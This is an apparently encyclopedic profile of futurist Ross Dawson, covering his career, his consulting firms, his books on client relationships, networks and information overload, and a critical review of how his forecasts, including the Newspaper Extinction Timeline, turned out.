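# Ross Dawson: his career as a futurist and his turn to Humans + AI

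## From finance and journalism to his own companies

Ross Dawson is an Australian futurist, author, entrepreneur and keynote speaker based in Sydney. He told Brunswick Group, a corporate advisory firm, that a futurist helps people and organizations think about the future so that they act better today. He comes to debates about AI from business, not from training AI models or researching their safety. Boards and executives pay him to explain what new technology will do to their companies. He told the interview podcast Imaginize.World that since generative AI arrived, he has focused completely on how people and AI can complement each other. His audience includes people who decide how large organizations use AI, so his opinions on jobs, risk and regulation have some practical influence.

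Almost everything on record about his early career comes from Dawson himself or from agencies that sell his talks.

### Jobs before 1996

Dawson told the story at greatest length in FuturePod's *Amplifying Cognition* (2024), an interview with Peter Hayward, who used to teach foresight at Swinburne University in Melbourne. Software produced the transcript, which misspells the name of at least one employer, so its wording may not be exact.

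Dawson comes from Canberra. His father took a job at the United Nations, and Dawson did almost all his schooling at the International School of Geneva, among pupils of 65 nationalities. He then studied physics in Britain. An older set of his official biographies lists the degree as an honours BSc from Bristol University. He wanted to know how the world worked, not to become a physicist, and "futurologist" was already on his list of possible occupations.

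Back in Australia, he sold computers to large businesses and became a product manager, which by his own description was still a sales role. He did not name the employer on the podcast, but it was probably NCR, the American computer company listed in his biographies. He then moved to stockbroking because he thought anyone who wants to understand the world has to understand money. He sold international equities for the investment bank Merrill Lynch. Champions Speakers' *Ross Dawson*, an agency profile with an unusually detailed timeline, dates that job to 1987, so the computer sales probably came a little earlier. At some point he also took a graduate diploma in applied finance at Macquarie University in Sydney.

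Broking did not suit him. Drawn partly by an interest in Zen, he flew to Japan with no job, no Japanese and nowhere to stay on the first night, and spent a year living in a Zen dojo. He found work as a financial journalist and was promoted several times, eventually moving to London to run capital markets worldwide for Thomson Financial, a financial information company. Champions Speakers dates the London post to 1994, which would put his years in Japan between 1987 and 1994.

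The official biographies summarize all this as "senior positions in London, Tokyo and Sydney". The phrase appears in InformIT's *Ross Dawson*, an early author page from his publisher, and is still in Ross Dawson's *Bios for event planners*, which he wrote or approved after his fifth book. It seems exaggerated compared with his account on the podcast. Global Director of Capital Markets was a senior post, but the jobs at NCR and Merrill Lynch were sales jobs near the start of his career, and he arrived in Tokyo unemployed. The biographies also leave out journalism, which he credits on the podcast with bringing him back to writing and communicating. The podcast account is more believable because it is less flattering.

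### Advanced Human Technologies and scenario planning

By the mid-1990s Dawson no longer wanted to be an employee. He had been studying neuro-linguistic programming, a coaching method that he describes as applied cognitive psychology but that has little scientific support. He returned to Australia intending to make a living from ideas, and in 1996 he founded Advanced Human Technologies (AHT), a consulting and later publishing firm.

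His first clients came largely from the industry he had just left. Dawson recalls in a blog post on investment management that he did two kinds of work in the later 1990s. One was knowledge management and "intellectual capital", meaning the skills, relationships and know-how that do not appear on a balance sheet. He thought investors could often learn more from these than from past financial results, and he worked with institutional investors on ways to value them. The other was scenario planning, which he applied to portfolio and risk management for asset managers and fund trustees. Some of this work went into his first book, on professional services.

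He came to scenario planning by accident. He told FuturePod that he was doing some freelance journalism and had pitched an article about business networks, so he looked through the telephone directory and found Australian Business Network. Oliver Freeman, who ran it, explained that it was the local offshoot of Global Business Network, a Californian scenario consultancy. Dawson signed up for its training programme, went to San Francisco for advanced work, and then joined Freeman on projects, including one about the future of Asia for Austrade, the Australian government's trade agency. He gave no dates, but in a conversation recorded in 2008 he said he had been involved with scenarios for a dozen years, which puts the telephone call at about 1996, the year he founded AHT.

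The other person in that conversation was Napier Collyns, a co-founder of Global Business Network and, in Dawson's words, the closest he has had to a mentor. Dawson published the transcript in *Conversations with scenario thinker and networker extraordinaire Napier Collyns*, which explains where the method came from. Collyns belonged to the team at the oil company Shell that developed modern scenario planning in the 1970s under Pierre Wack. The team had learned that it ran out of ideas when it spoke only to colleagues. So when Collyns, Peter Schwartz and three others set up Global Business Network, they wanted outsiders attached to it. Collyns listed about 400 candidates, any of whom a single founder could veto, and around 60 remained.

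Scenario planning starts with a client's decision, such as whether a bank should close its branches. The team lists everything likely to shape the bank's surroundings over the period and sorts the list. Ross Dawson's *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decisions* calls long-term trends that will hold however the future unfolds "driving forces", and matters that could go either way "critical uncertainties". An ageing population is a driving force, and how quickly customers take to new technology is a critical uncertainty.

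Next the team turns each uncertainty into a line between two opposite outcomes. *Scenarios*, a British government worksheet for people who run these workshops, recommends at least ten uncertainties to begin with, all of them both important and hard to call. The facilitator then picks two lines and crosses them. Two outcomes on each of two lines give 2 × 2 = 4 futures. (A third line would give eight, which is more than most boards can hold in their heads.) UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, offers an example with the pace of technological adoption on one line and the level of social cohesion on the other:

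| | Fast adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **High cohesion** | A thriving, inclusive digital society | A united society whose technology stagnates |
| **Low cohesion** | Technological elites beside marginalized communities | A divided society with little innovation |

The team writes a short history of how the world arrived at each box, and the client then tests its plans against all four. Closing every branch might look sensible in the top left box but reckless in the top right, where people trust their bank but still want to visit it in person. The bank may choose a slower plan that does tolerably well in every box, or it may identify early signs that one of the scenarios is coming true.

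Ross Dawson's *Scenario planning in action* (2012) sets four conditions for a good set of scenarios. They must be relevant to the decision, distinct from one another, individually believable, and together wide enough to cover the uncertainties that matter. These conditions rule out the common habit of writing hopeful, middling and gloomy versions of the same forecast. The method's main weakness is that even scenarios that meet them depend entirely on the choice of the two lines. A shock that lies on neither line may not appear in any of the four boxes.

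Dawson told FuturePod that the point of using scenarios is scenario thinking, not scenario planning. He said education and corporate life train leaders to have an opinion about what will happen, and the exercise gets them to take several quite different futures seriously at once. He calls this enriching their mental models, the internal pictures of how things work that guide people's decisions. He takes it as a sign of success when a participant says, in effect, "I hadn't thought that was possible." That reaction is a fair test of whether the workshop surprised anyone, but a poor test of whether the client went on to make better decisions.

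Dawson and Collyns did not quite agree about what scenarios are for. Collyns thought it dangerous for a company to publish a scenario it wanted to come true, as Shell had recently done, because the chances of success were relatively small. He also worried that people who have chosen a future begin to drop unorthodox thinkers from their networks. Dawson accepted that an organization trying to create one specific future would get it wrong, but he thought a compelling scenario could win support for a wider cause such as the environment or health. By 2024 he had gone further. He still told FuturePod that the scenarios in a set should be equally plausible and carry no weights, but he also described himself as a professional optimist whose job is to "accentuate the positives", and he argued that even a tiny chance of a good future creates a duty to work for it. A facilitator can do both with some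 care, but repeatedly steering the group towards the hopeful scenario gives it more weight than the others.

In 2008 Dawson told Collyns that he had not seen large organizations become vastly more willing to think in scenarios. In 2024 he believed that the turmoil of the 2020s had made leaders more ready for uncertainty, but he added that his clients were a skewed sample because they had chosen to work with him.

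### Future Exploration Network and the Future of Media Summit

For its first decade, AHT was a consultancy that did some futures work. *Foresight Practice in Australia* (Ramos 2004), a survey for the Australian Foresight Institute at Swinburne, lists more than fifty practitioners and organizations. It includes Freeman and the agency he ran with the writer Richard Neville, which built custom scenarios for Australian businesses, but not Dawson or AHT. The omission proves little, because Ramos worked from 23 returned questionnaires and a search of websites and other literature, and warned that the list was incomplete. But it fits Dawson's own recollection that he would not have called himself a full-time futurist until some years after his scenario training.

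He dates that point to 2006, when he founded Future Exploration Network (FEN). *Launching Future Exploration Network* announced it as the home for much of his work from then on. The post is undated, but it appears on his blog among entries about events in April and May 2006. His partner was Richard Watson, a trend-watcher with whom he had already done a large scenario project for a bank. Watson would broaden the client's thinking and Dawson would turn the result into strategy. They chose four themes (global business, technology, media and financial services) and planned to bring in outside experts for each project, much as Global Business Network had done. Dawson became chairman and kept AHT for more traditional consulting. Watson later founded a scenario consultancy with Freeman, and the two wrote the book *Futurevision* together.

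FEN's first public venture was the Future of Media Summit, held simultaneously in Sydney and San Francisco on 18 and 19 July 2006 with a live video link. A few days beforehand, Dawson (2006) expected well over 100 people in Sydney and nearly 50 in San Francisco. Martin (2006), who blogged about online news, named Chris Anderson, Craig Newmark and Moira Gunn among those taking part across the link. He called the link "something of a highlight" and a good model for other conferences, though he found the day too compressed and thought several sessions could have run much longer. He was hardly neutral, since he had chaired a panel in Sydney. The blog Personalize Media was much more critical, though its author avoided such conferences and was relying on what he had read. He had done a video conference link himself in about 1996, and he found in the material mostly guesses about the present and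 ideas he had been presenting since around 1999.

Future Exploration Network's *Future of Media Report 2006* (2006) accompanied the event and contained market figures, maps of the alliances between media companies, and a one-page diagram of the industry called a strategic framework. FEN released the diagram under a licence that let anyone reuse it, even commercially, if they credited the source and shared any changes on the same terms. This approach suits a speaker, who can give away a framework and sell the talk or workshop that explains it. In Future Exploration Network's *Future of Media Report 2008* (2008), Dawson presented the summit and report as an annual pair. Maloney (2008), in *Future of Media Summit*, recommended the third edition to an online group that June. Dawson recalls that the video-linked summits ran for five years.

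Dawson had been doing scenario work since the 1990s, so 2006 marks a change in how he presented himself more than a change in his work. When people ask how to become a futurist, he likes to reply, "You claim you are, and people either believe you or they don't." By 2006 he felt that two books and a decade of projects had given him enough credibility to make the claim, and he did so publicly through FEN and the summit.

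In *Launch of RossDawson.com*, Dawson (2007) wrote that he would put a little less energy into growing his organizations to make room for another book, more speaking and more solo work with clients. That November he opened two nearly identical websites. The second left out his contact details because speaking bureaux do not like their customers contacting speakers directly.

### What the business sells

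That solo practice is still the core of the business. In 2026, Dawson's website lists keynote speeches, briefings for boards and executives, strategy offsites and scenario planning. According to an older page from Dawson, his strategy sessions range from executive teams of six to ten people to leadership programmes of 300 or more, and FEN can supply a team of experts for the larger scenario projects. BigSpeak's *Ross Dawson*, another agency listing, prices a keynote at a US event at $20,001 to $30,000.

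Around 2014, Dawson's work as a futurist took him back to investment management after most of a decade away. SimCorp, which makes software for investment managers, brought him to its user conference in Amsterdam, where he gave a keynote on the future of the industry and ran a half-day class for senior attendees. He was surprised to find the industry arguing over virtually the same issues as before, including fees, talent and active versus passive management. He still expected disruption and saw opportunities to help firms prepare for it.

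Dawson's own count of the countries where he has spoken or run workshops has risen over the years, from 29 in older biographies to "over 30" in later ones and 35 in *Ross Dawson*, his profile on the community platform Circle. He joined Circle in March 2026 and also uses the profile to describe his current focus on Humans + AI. His website still had "over 30" that year, which is consistent with 35.

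The client lists are also self-reported. The later biographies name American Express, Citibank, Coca-Cola, Google, Procter & Gamble and Visa, among others. These are plausible clients for a speaker who charges his fees, but each could have hired him for a year of consulting or for a single speech, and the biographies do not distinguish between the two.

Ross Dawson's influence rankings are less impressive once their sources are known. Older biographies call him one of the 30 most influential people in the world in crowdfunding. The agency Champions Speakers traces this to a 2014 list of "thought leaders" from Evolve and OurCrowd, a crowdfunding company. His ranking among the world's top six in Enterprise 2.0, the use of social web tools inside companies, appears to rest on a 2010 list from SeekOmega and CloudAve. A third ranking, from 2007, named him one of the 40 biggest players in Australia's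 digital age. The biographies credit it to *Digital Media* magazine, but the agency credits it to *B&T*. Champions Speakers presents all three as recognition of his authority "within the AI industry", although the lists cover crowdfunding, workplace software and digital business.

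## The books and their main ideas

Dawson published five books between 2000 and 2022. In all of them he advises people in business and supports his arguments mostly with examples of what companies and individuals have done.

### Developing Knowledge-Based Client Relationships

Dawson's *Developing Knowledge-Based Client Relationships* (2000) addresses a familiar problem for lawyers, accountants and consultants, whose clients can usually find someone cheaper. Once several firms can produce the same contract or market study, they end up competing on price. Dawson wanted firms to help their clients learn more and make better decisions, because a rival cannot copy that kind of help as easily as it can copy a document.

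Dawson distinguishes "black-box" firms, which deliver a result without showing how they got there, from "knowledge-based" firms, which make the client more capable along the way. He had experienced the black-box approach as a patient in Japan, where doctors repeatedly gave him unlabelled drugs without telling him what they were or what was wrong with him.

Suppose a supermarket chain asks strategy consultants whether it should open shops in a neighbouring country. A black-box firm collects data for three months and presents a recommendation, which the directors can follow or reject. Even if the recommendation is right, the directors will know little more about how to decide when the chain considers another country two years later.

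A knowledge-based firm would feed its analysis into the directors' own discussions. Dawson, in *Transforming clients and executives*, an extract from the book with a later introduction, describes three ways to improve a client's mental models:

- **Make them explicit.** The consultants get the directors to state what they have been assuming, perhaps that foreign shoppers care about price as much as shoppers at home.
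- **Integrate them.** The finance director thinks about leases and the marketing director about the brand. The consultants build a common framework that shows where the two differ, without trying to make them think alike.
- **Enrich them.** The consultants put forward a possibility the directors had not considered, such as selling through a local partner. They have to fit it to how the directors already think, because clients may reject a clumsy challenge and resent the person who made it.

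Dawson supports this with the law of requisite variety, which comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby formulated the law in the 1950s. He showed that a controller needs enough different responses to cope with the disturbances it faces. If six disturbances each call for a different response and a manager has only two, there will still be at least 6 ÷ 2 = 3 different results. Dawson concludes that people need mental models at least as varied and flexible as the world they work in. Nobody has such models, but Ashby's law requires a manager to match only the changes that would affect the result.

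The commercial argument is a "virtuous circle" in which a client who learns something useful becomes more open with the firm, which then understands the client better and can tailor its next work more closely. In the second edition of *Developing Knowledge-Based Client Relationships*, Dawson calls the result positive lock-in, meaning that clients stay because they get more value, not because leaving is hard. But two of his three foundations for positive lock-in also make leaving hard. The client knows the firm well and would have to start from scratch with another, and the firm has become embedded in the client's processes. There is also some tension between teaching clients to decide for themselves and wanting them to keep coming back.

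The second edition of *Developing Knowledge-Based Client Relationships* appeared in May 2005, and about half of it was new. Dawson changed the subtitle from "The Future of Professional Services" to "Leadership in Professional Services" because he had seen a weakness in his original advice. He explained on his blog that even a firm that takes this approach brilliantly gains nothing if its clients do not recognize the value, so the firm has to lead them into it.

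### Living Networks

Financial Times/Prentice Hall published *Living Networks* in November 2002. Dawson had shifted his focus from the relationship between a firm and its client to the connections among everyone. He wanted to know what happens to business when information and ideas can travel between people at almost no cost.

Dawson begins *Living Networks* with the mathematics of small worlds. Suppose 20 people stand in a circle and each knows only the two nearest people on either side. A message can move at most two places per step, so it takes five steps to reach the person directly opposite, who is ten places away.

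If person 1 now meets person 11, directly opposite, a message between them takes one step instead of five, and person 1 can reach anyone in the circle in three. Persons 6 and 16, who are far from both ends of the new link, are still five steps apart. If they meet as well, nobody in the circle is more than four steps from anyone else. Two introductions between near neighbours would shorten routes much less, which is why Dawson stresses the importance of people who connect separate groups.

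He then compares society with a brain. By his figures, a brain has about 100 billion neurons, each able to trigger about 1,000 others, so any two are no more than four or five steps apart. The world had about six billion people, and the average person in a developed country knew around 300. If no two people shared acquaintances, four steps would reach 300⁴ = 8.1 billion people, more than the world's population at the time. Circles of friends overlap heavily, so real chains are longer.

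Dawson calls the result a "global brain", and credits Herbert Spencer, H. G. Wells and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin with earlier versions of the idea. In his account, a network with short paths between people also has to do two things to work as a mind. It has to generate ideas, which happens as people combine what they hear from others, and filter information, which happens as people point one another to what is worth reading. He calls the second process collaborative filtering. Early examples were Amazon's recommendations and Google's ranking of pages by the links they receive. "Information overload is the defining feature of our times," he wrote, twenty years before he published a book devoted to the subject.

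He also saw two dangers in the global brain. It left out most of the world, since half of humanity had never made a telephone call. And if everyone connected to it came to think alike, there would be little point in connecting them, because different perspectives make mental models richer.

The "flow economy" is his name for what this does to companies. Phones, computers and televisions were taking over one another's functions, while supermarkets were selling banking and banks were moving into retailing. Dawson concluded that the idea of an industry was losing its meaning, and that a company should work out which of six elements it supplies in the flow of information:

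| Element | What it covers | One of Dawson's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Shared technical rules | Rival formats for streaming audio and video |
| Relationships | Direct ties to the customer | Virgin Mobile, which sold another company's phone service |
| Connectivity | The lines and networks | Global Crossing, which laid fibre-optic cable |
| Interfaces | What people see and touch | Logitech keyboards with a button for Google |
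| Content | What people watch, read or hear | Disney's *Snow White* on DVD |
| Services | Things done for the customer | Payments through a bank |

Dawson thought relationships were usually worth the most. Virgin Mobile signed up a million customers in less than a year without owning a network, while Global Crossing raised over $20 billion for its cables and filed for bankruptcy protection when the price of bandwidth fell.

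A company using the framework first defines its present position, then looks for a better one, then moves. Nokia, for example, made handsets, but phone companies sold them and often knew far more about the buyers. Nokia set up Club Nokia in 26 countries so that it could offer games, ring tones and support to handset owners directly. Dawson thought this direct contact with customers was worth at least as much to Nokia as the services. The framework is good for identifying what a company lacks, but less useful for judging which combinations will be profitable. Dawson named AOL Time Warner as one of the few firms able to attempt all six elements, but AOL and Time Warner separated in 2009.

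Dawson's argument about innovation begins with specialization: as knowledge deepens, each expert covers less of it. Even IBM, with 3,400 research staff and a budget of over $5 billion, could not cover everything. His alternative is distributed innovation, in which several organizations develop an idea and share what it earns. When a 1990 American law gave DuPont five years to replace the refrigerant Freon, the company divided the work among more than 30 universities, laboratories and businesses. In four years they had a substitute and a way to manufacture it, and every participant received licensing income.

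His other main example, IBM's alphaWorks unit, is weaker. The unit let outside programmers try early software, and 40% of what it posted ended up in IBM products or was licensed to other firms. Dawson compares this with a usual success rate of about 10%. But alphaWorks chose promising technologies to post, so outside help may explain only part of the difference.

He treats generating ideas and developing them as separate jobs that need different kinds of collaboration. His model was his own psychedelic funk band, Transceptor, which improvised freely and later worked the best passages into songs.

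Dawson's advice for free agents, people who work for themselves, follows from the small-world example. He warns that online marketplaces expose freelancers to competitors anywhere in the world, and he quotes a graphic designer in Virginia who had to cut his prices to get work. He advises freelancers to avoid becoming interchangeable by developing a distinct speciality, building wide connections and making themselves useful to a community. Dawson had benefited from his own connections when he needed a literary agent. He sent one email, to Napier Collyns, who introduced him to the agent who helped get *Living Networks* published.

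Dawson suggests that writers and musicians should first distribute their own work to prove that it has an audience. They should then use a publisher for its credibility, distribution and willingness to take the financial risk, and go back to selling direct once they are well known. Dawson himself skipped the first stage and started with established publishers. He then self-published his next two books and returned to a large publisher for the fifth.

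*Living Networks* came out during the dot-com bust, and Dawson wrote in *Launch of Living Networks* that it had probably received less attention than it would have a year or two later. He reissued it after five years, with every chapter free to download, and again for its twentieth anniversary, promoting it as a book that had foreseen the rise of social networks.

### Two practical guides

Dawson's next two books apply parts of *Living Networks* to specific tasks. *Implementing Enterprise 2.0* (2009) is a guide to using web technologies inside organizations to help staff find and share knowledge. *Getting Results from Crowds* (2011) covers crowdsourcing, which means giving work or problems to a large group of outsiders, usually online. It looks at the online market for work mainly from the hiring business's side, whereas *Living Networks* advised freelancers.

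His own firm, Advanced Human Technologies, published both books. That gave him control and a larger share of any profit, but it also meant that no outside publisher had to judge either book worth the money. The books also suited his consulting business, since a company that buys a guide to crowdsourcing may well want help with it.

### Thriving on Overload

Dawson's *Thriving on Overload* (McGraw-Hill, 2022) returns to the problem of too much information, this time from the individual's point of view. He also turned his interviews for the book into a podcast. He proposes five "powers", which he presents as abilities anyone can develop. They are easiest to follow through an example, such as the working day of a city transport planner who must recommend by Friday whether to order electric buses.

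The first power is purpose, or knowing why you want the information. Before opening her email, the planner writes down the decision she has to make and what would change her mind. Dawson writes in *The Power of Purpose*, the opening of the first chapter, that understanding the "why" lets people design the "how" of their information habits.

Framing comes next. O'Reilly's *The Power of Framing* describes it as building maps of concepts that help people see connections and make sense of what is new. The planner draws a map showing that the depot's electricity supply limits the number of chargers, which in turn limits how many buses can leave at six in the morning.

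The map helps her with filtering, which means choosing the information that serves her. She picks a trade newsletter, an alert for news from the electricity company, and reports from two cities that already run electric buses. She ignores a manufacturer's announcement of a record-breaking battery because it would not change anything on her map.

Attention means deciding how to use her awareness at each point in the day. The publisher's description of *Thriving on Overload* on O'Reilly includes both close focus and chance discovery under attention. From nine until half past ten she reads the reports with her email closed, then answers messages. After lunch she takes a walk, which also counts because regenerating is one of Dawson's modes of attention. She then spends half an hour following links with no particular aim, and learns that a third city's buses stood idle for a year while the city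 waited for a bigger electricity supply.

The last power is synthesis, which means combining many ideas into a judgement. According to the description reproduced by the business writer Peter Fisk, synthesis helps people see opportunities first and make better decisions. At four o'clock the planner adds the third city to her map and realizes that the electricity supply will determine the timetable. She recommends ordering the new supply at once and the buses later.

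Each power depends on the others. The planner needed the map to know what to ignore, and she would have missed the deciding fact without the unplanned half hour. At the start of the final chapter, *From Overload to Abundance* (O'Reilly), Dawson advises readers to combine the powers in a way that suits their own minds.

It is harder to say how much difference the five powers make. In *Thriving amid information overload with Ross Dawson*, an episode of the podcast Awesome at Your Job, the host asked for research showing what people could achieve by mastering them, and Dawson began his answer by listing the powers. The advice on attention has the firmest support. Crossmap's *Thriving on Overload* (2022), a reader's review, highlights his point that nobody can multitask and that people work better the longer they stay in one mode. The claim about multitasking is a little too strong, since most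 people can walk and talk at the same time, but psychologists have repeatedly found that switching between demanding tasks slows people down and causes mistakes.

### Reviews and endorsements

Jenny Tabakoff briefly reviewed the first book in the *Sydney Morning Herald* in March 2000, and Philippa Yelland briefly reviewed the second there in April 2003. The most prominent reviewer, Richard Susskind, a British writer on the future of the legal profession, reviewed the second edition of the first book for *The Times* in June 2005 and described the original as a bestseller.

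Dawson reports that the first edition went through five printings, topped Amazon's list for Australia for two months and spent over two years among the 20 best-selling books among staff at the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche. That is a good result for a specialist book, though a book needs far fewer sales to climb a list covering one country or one employer than a general one. He also reports that *BOSS* magazine named the second edition one of the best books of 2005.

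Susskind may have had a connection to Dawson or the book before he reviewed it. Ross Dawson's *Praise for Developing Knowledge-Based Client Relationship 2nd Edition* quotes him calling Dawson "a master" at deepening client relationships. The quotation is attributed to him as author of *The Future of Law*, with no mention of *The Times*, so it looks more like an endorsement written for the publisher than a line from his review.

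The endorsements of *Living Networks* are warmer than the reviews but much less independent. Seth Godin, David Maister and Napier Collyns all praised the book, and Dawson presents all three as examples to follow in his chapter on free agents. Business authors commonly ask people they admire for endorsements. *Thriving on Overload* also has endorsements, from Nir Eyal, who writes about distraction, and Nick Abrahams, a lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright.

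A more useful opinion comes from a blogger who says he does not really know Dawson. In Learnlets' *coping with information* (2023), he found the book coherent and full of useful observations, but he remained a fan of Harold Jarche's simpler method of seeking information, making sense of it and sharing it. He noted that Dawson spells out purpose, which Jarche leaves implicit.

Dawson's five powers do not include sharing. In 2002, under the heading "Collaborative filtering saves humanity!", he had expected people to deal with overload largely by filtering for one another. By 2022 he was teaching individuals to filter for themselves. Social media may explain some of the change. Its feeds also use other people's behaviour to choose what each person sees, but their owners profit from keeping people looking. In 2024 Dawson told FuturePod that people must choose whether to respond to those trying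 to "hijack our attention".

### The idea that recurs

Dawson's first book had a section titled "Enriching Mental Models", and he told FuturePod that the idea was still central to his work. In 2000 he expected a good consultant to enrich people's mental models. In 2002 he gave that role to a network of people with different views, and by 2022 to habits that readers could build for themselves. In each case he believed that people think better when someone has carefully designed their knowledge, connections and tools.

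He does not think more information or more connections alone will do this. On the podcast he said the global brain could fairly be called schizophrenic, and that some people were choosing "cognitive devolution" by taking in whatever was easiest to digest. He judged AI by the standard he had once set for consultants, that even a good answer is only "somewhat useful" if the person receiving it learns nothing.

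## How his forecasts turned out

Dawson's books mostly give advice, but his reputation as a futurist rests largely on two forecasts. In *Living Networks* (2002), he foresaw social networks. His Newspaper Extinction Timeline, a 2010 chart, predicted the year when printed newspapers would become insignificant in each of about fifty countries.

### Social networks in 2002

The claim about social networks is based on the first chapter of *Living Networks*, where Dawson wrote that "media is becoming a participatory sport". Anyone could follow what a vast number of other people were seeing and thinking, or contribute as well. His examples included Slashdot, a technology news site whose readers submitted the stories and rated one another's comments, and weblogs, which already had over half a million writers.

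In the same chapter, Dawson introduces "micro-messages", his name for text messages and instant messages. He argued that people need a good reason to write a letter or make a telephone call but not to send a text, so they send things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Many teenagers were already using texts to share their daily experiences and thoughts. This explains well why Twitter later caught on. But texts went to people the sender had chosen, while most posts on Twitter are public, a difference Dawson does not anticipate in the chapter. In later commentary on it, he acknowledges that his examples were SMS and instant messaging.

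Social network sites already existed when *Living Networks* came out in November 2002. *Social Network Sites* (boyd and Ellison, 2008) defines them as sites where members can build a profile, list their connections and browse other members' lists. The first site to meet that definition was SixDegrees.com, which launched in 1997, attracted millions of users and closed in 2000. LiveJournal followed in 1999, LunarStorm in Sweden in 2000, Ryze in 2001 and Friendster in 2002. The first chapter of *Living Networks* mentions none of them. The closest thing in it is the "buddy list" of an instant messaging service, which other users could not see.

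Dawson deserves credit for telling executives to take participatory media seriously during the dot-com bust, when many had lost interest in the internet. Later descriptions of the book claim more. A short biography of Dawson as a competition judge in 2013, on the BBC's *What If?*, says that it "in 2002 predicted the social networking revolution". That line may well come from his own publicity, since a promotional biography on VoiceAmerica, an online radio network, says the book "foresaw the social networking revolution". The New York Times credit dates from October of the same year, and Dawson describes it as an acknowledgement that the book anticipated the rise of social networks.

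### The list of 31

For the book's twentieth anniversary, Dawson published a list of 30 things it had "accurately anticipated", and in 2023 he added a thirty-first, Humans + AI. He wrote that he had got it "pretty much all correct". None of the passages he quotes gives a year by which anything would happen. Five entries show the range:

| Entry | What Dawson wrote in 2002 | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
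| Subscription music | If $10 a month bought unlimited music, most buyers would sign up and the industry would double | Prediction with a number but no date |
| Mobile broadband | People would make video calls and play online games on the move | General trend |
| Streaming | Content would be accessible anywhere, on any device | General trend |
| Traffic data from phones | The first firms were using phone signals to map delays | Description of something that existed |
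| Work platforms | Elance and similar sites were matching freelancers with clients | Description of something that existed |

The music entry is the easiest to check. The doubling comes from comparing the average of $60 a year that American music buyers were spending on CDs with a $10 monthly subscription, which comes to $120 a year. Dawson was right that subscriptions would win, but wrong to say the rest happened "exactly" as he described. American recorded-music revenue was only about a quarter higher in 2022 than in 2002, and lower after inflation.

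The descriptions still took some judgement, since many new ventures were competing for attention in 2002 and Dawson picked out several ideas that lasted. But he chose the entries himself and included no misses, so the list is not evidence of how often he was right. For example, he quotes the "participatory sport" passage but not his comment a few lines later that most people "will always choose to access a common frame on the world" through mass media. That claim is much harder to defend now that social media feeds show each person different news.

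### Six forecasts for 2016

Dawson has also made forecasts with dates. He used the success of *Living Networks* to introduce six forecasts in a press release, *Futurist proved correct! …and today describes the extraordinary social technologies of 2016*, and apologised for the hyperbole when he posted it. Technology Decisions published the forecasts in October 2009 as *Futurist describes the extraordinary social technologies of 2016*. According to the release, the book discussed social networks "years before MySpace or Facebook existed", but MySpace began in 2003 and Facebook in early 2004, so the gap was little more than a year.

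Four of the six forecasts failed:

- Many people would wear video glasses as they commuted. Hardly anyone did.
- More than 40% of adults would work independently. No rich country came close.
- Automated systems would replace almost all call centre staff. Call centres still employed millions of people.
- People would control computers by thought. A few patients in medical trials could, but that was already true in 2009.

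The other two were partly right. Dawson had expected people to record their lives almost continuously. By 2016 they were sharing a great deal of video, but few recorded that much. Public ratings helped people choose a driver or a holiday flat, but rarely an employee or a date. Dawson often predicted a change correctly but misjudged how fast it would come. Natural telephone conversations with computers, for instance, became practical only in the 2020s.

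### The Newspaper Extinction Timeline

The timeline grew out of a forecast for Australia. In August 2010, ahead of a speech to newspaper publishers in Sydney, Dawson predicted that newspapers as people knew them would be irrelevant there by 2022. Journalism.co.uk's *Australia's newspapers will be irrelevant by 2022, claims media strategist* reported that he also expected basic news-reading devices to cost less than $10 by 2020. The forecast attracted international attention. In *Launch of Newspaper Extinction Timeline for every country in the world*, Dawson (2010) explained that he wanted the timeline to show how much the date would vary between countries.

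In *Newspaper extinction timeline*, Dawson (2010) put the United States first, in 2017, followed by Britain and Iceland in 2019, Australia and Hong Kong in 2022, Germany in 2030 and Argentina in 2039. Countries not named on the chart would follow in 2040 or later.

His best argument was about fixed costs. Suppose presses and delivery vans cost a newspaper $10 million a year. With 100,000 readers that is $100 each, but with 40,000 it is $250, and advertisers leave along with the readers. Eventually the publisher has to stop printing even though thousands of people would still buy the paper. For this reason Dawson, in *Further explanation and answers to 6 questions on the Newspaper Extinction Timeline*, rejected simply extending past trends. His predictions about technology were less successful. He expected companies to give tablets away "very soon" and digital paper to replace ordinary paper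 in many developed countries by the end of the decade. Readers moved mainly to phones instead.

The chart does not define "insignificant" in numbers. About two weeks after the launch, Dawson set the threshold at less than 2% of media revenues, so that people could hold him to account. In *Review of the Newspaper Extinction Timeline*, Dawson (2017) gave it as less than 2.5% of total advertising revenue and did not explain the change. The two tests could give different results, because only media revenues include what readers pay for their papers.

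The American forecast clearly fails the advertising test. *Decline of News-on-paper* (Dawson, 2017) puts newspapers' advertising revenue at $18 billion in 2016, with close to 70% of it, or about $12.6 billion, from print. American advertisers spent roughly $200 billion that year, so print newspapers had about 6.3% of the total, two and a half times the 2.5% threshold. To reach that threshold in 2017, their print advertising would have had to fall by about 60% in a single year.

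The outcome in Australia is less clear. Google's *De-classified* (2020) reports figures from the economics firm AlphaBeta on classified advertising, once a major source of newspapers' income. Newspapers' share of it fell from 96% in 2002 to 12% in 2018, and their revenue from it fell by about 85%. Google had an interest in blaming specialist sites for property, cars and jobs, because it was resisting a proposed law that would make it pay publishers for news. The figures support Dawson's view of where the industry was heading, but they cover only one kind of advertising and stop four years before his deadline, so they cannot show whether print fell below 2.5% of all advertising.

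Dawson's date of 2022 for Australian newspapers becoming "irrelevant" was too early, by the ordinary meaning of the word. *The Australian*, *The Sydney Morning Herald* and the *Herald Sun* still came out in print every weekday. Smaller papers fared worse, and in 2020 News Corp stopped printing more than 100 local and regional titles. In his 2017 review, Dawson had expected some small community papers to outlast the city dailies.

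### Critics and the defence of provocation

Dawson estimated that the timeline had more than a million views in its first two weeks. In *Reactions to the Newspaper Extinction Timeline*, he reported that most of those who responded doubted that newspapers would decline so fast, and that a few called the chart "complete rubbish". Readers of the media news site Mumbrella had already expressed similar doubts about the August forecast. One, who had worked in advertising at the publisher Fairfax, recalled hearing the same prediction in the early 2000s, with 2010 as the deadline. Another worked on the free commuter paper *mX*, which closed in 2015, and replied that it had just increased its print run.

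Other critics objected that Dawson had not explained his method or data. The chart lists seven global factors and six groups of national ones, from the price of tablets to literacy, but gives no weights or formula for turning them into a year. An outsider could not work out why Denmark's date was 2023 and Sweden's was 2025. Dawson answered that "we have no data on the future" and listed some of his sources, including industry reports and telecommunications statistics. That did not answer the objection, since a forecaster can still show how he used present data to reach a particular date.

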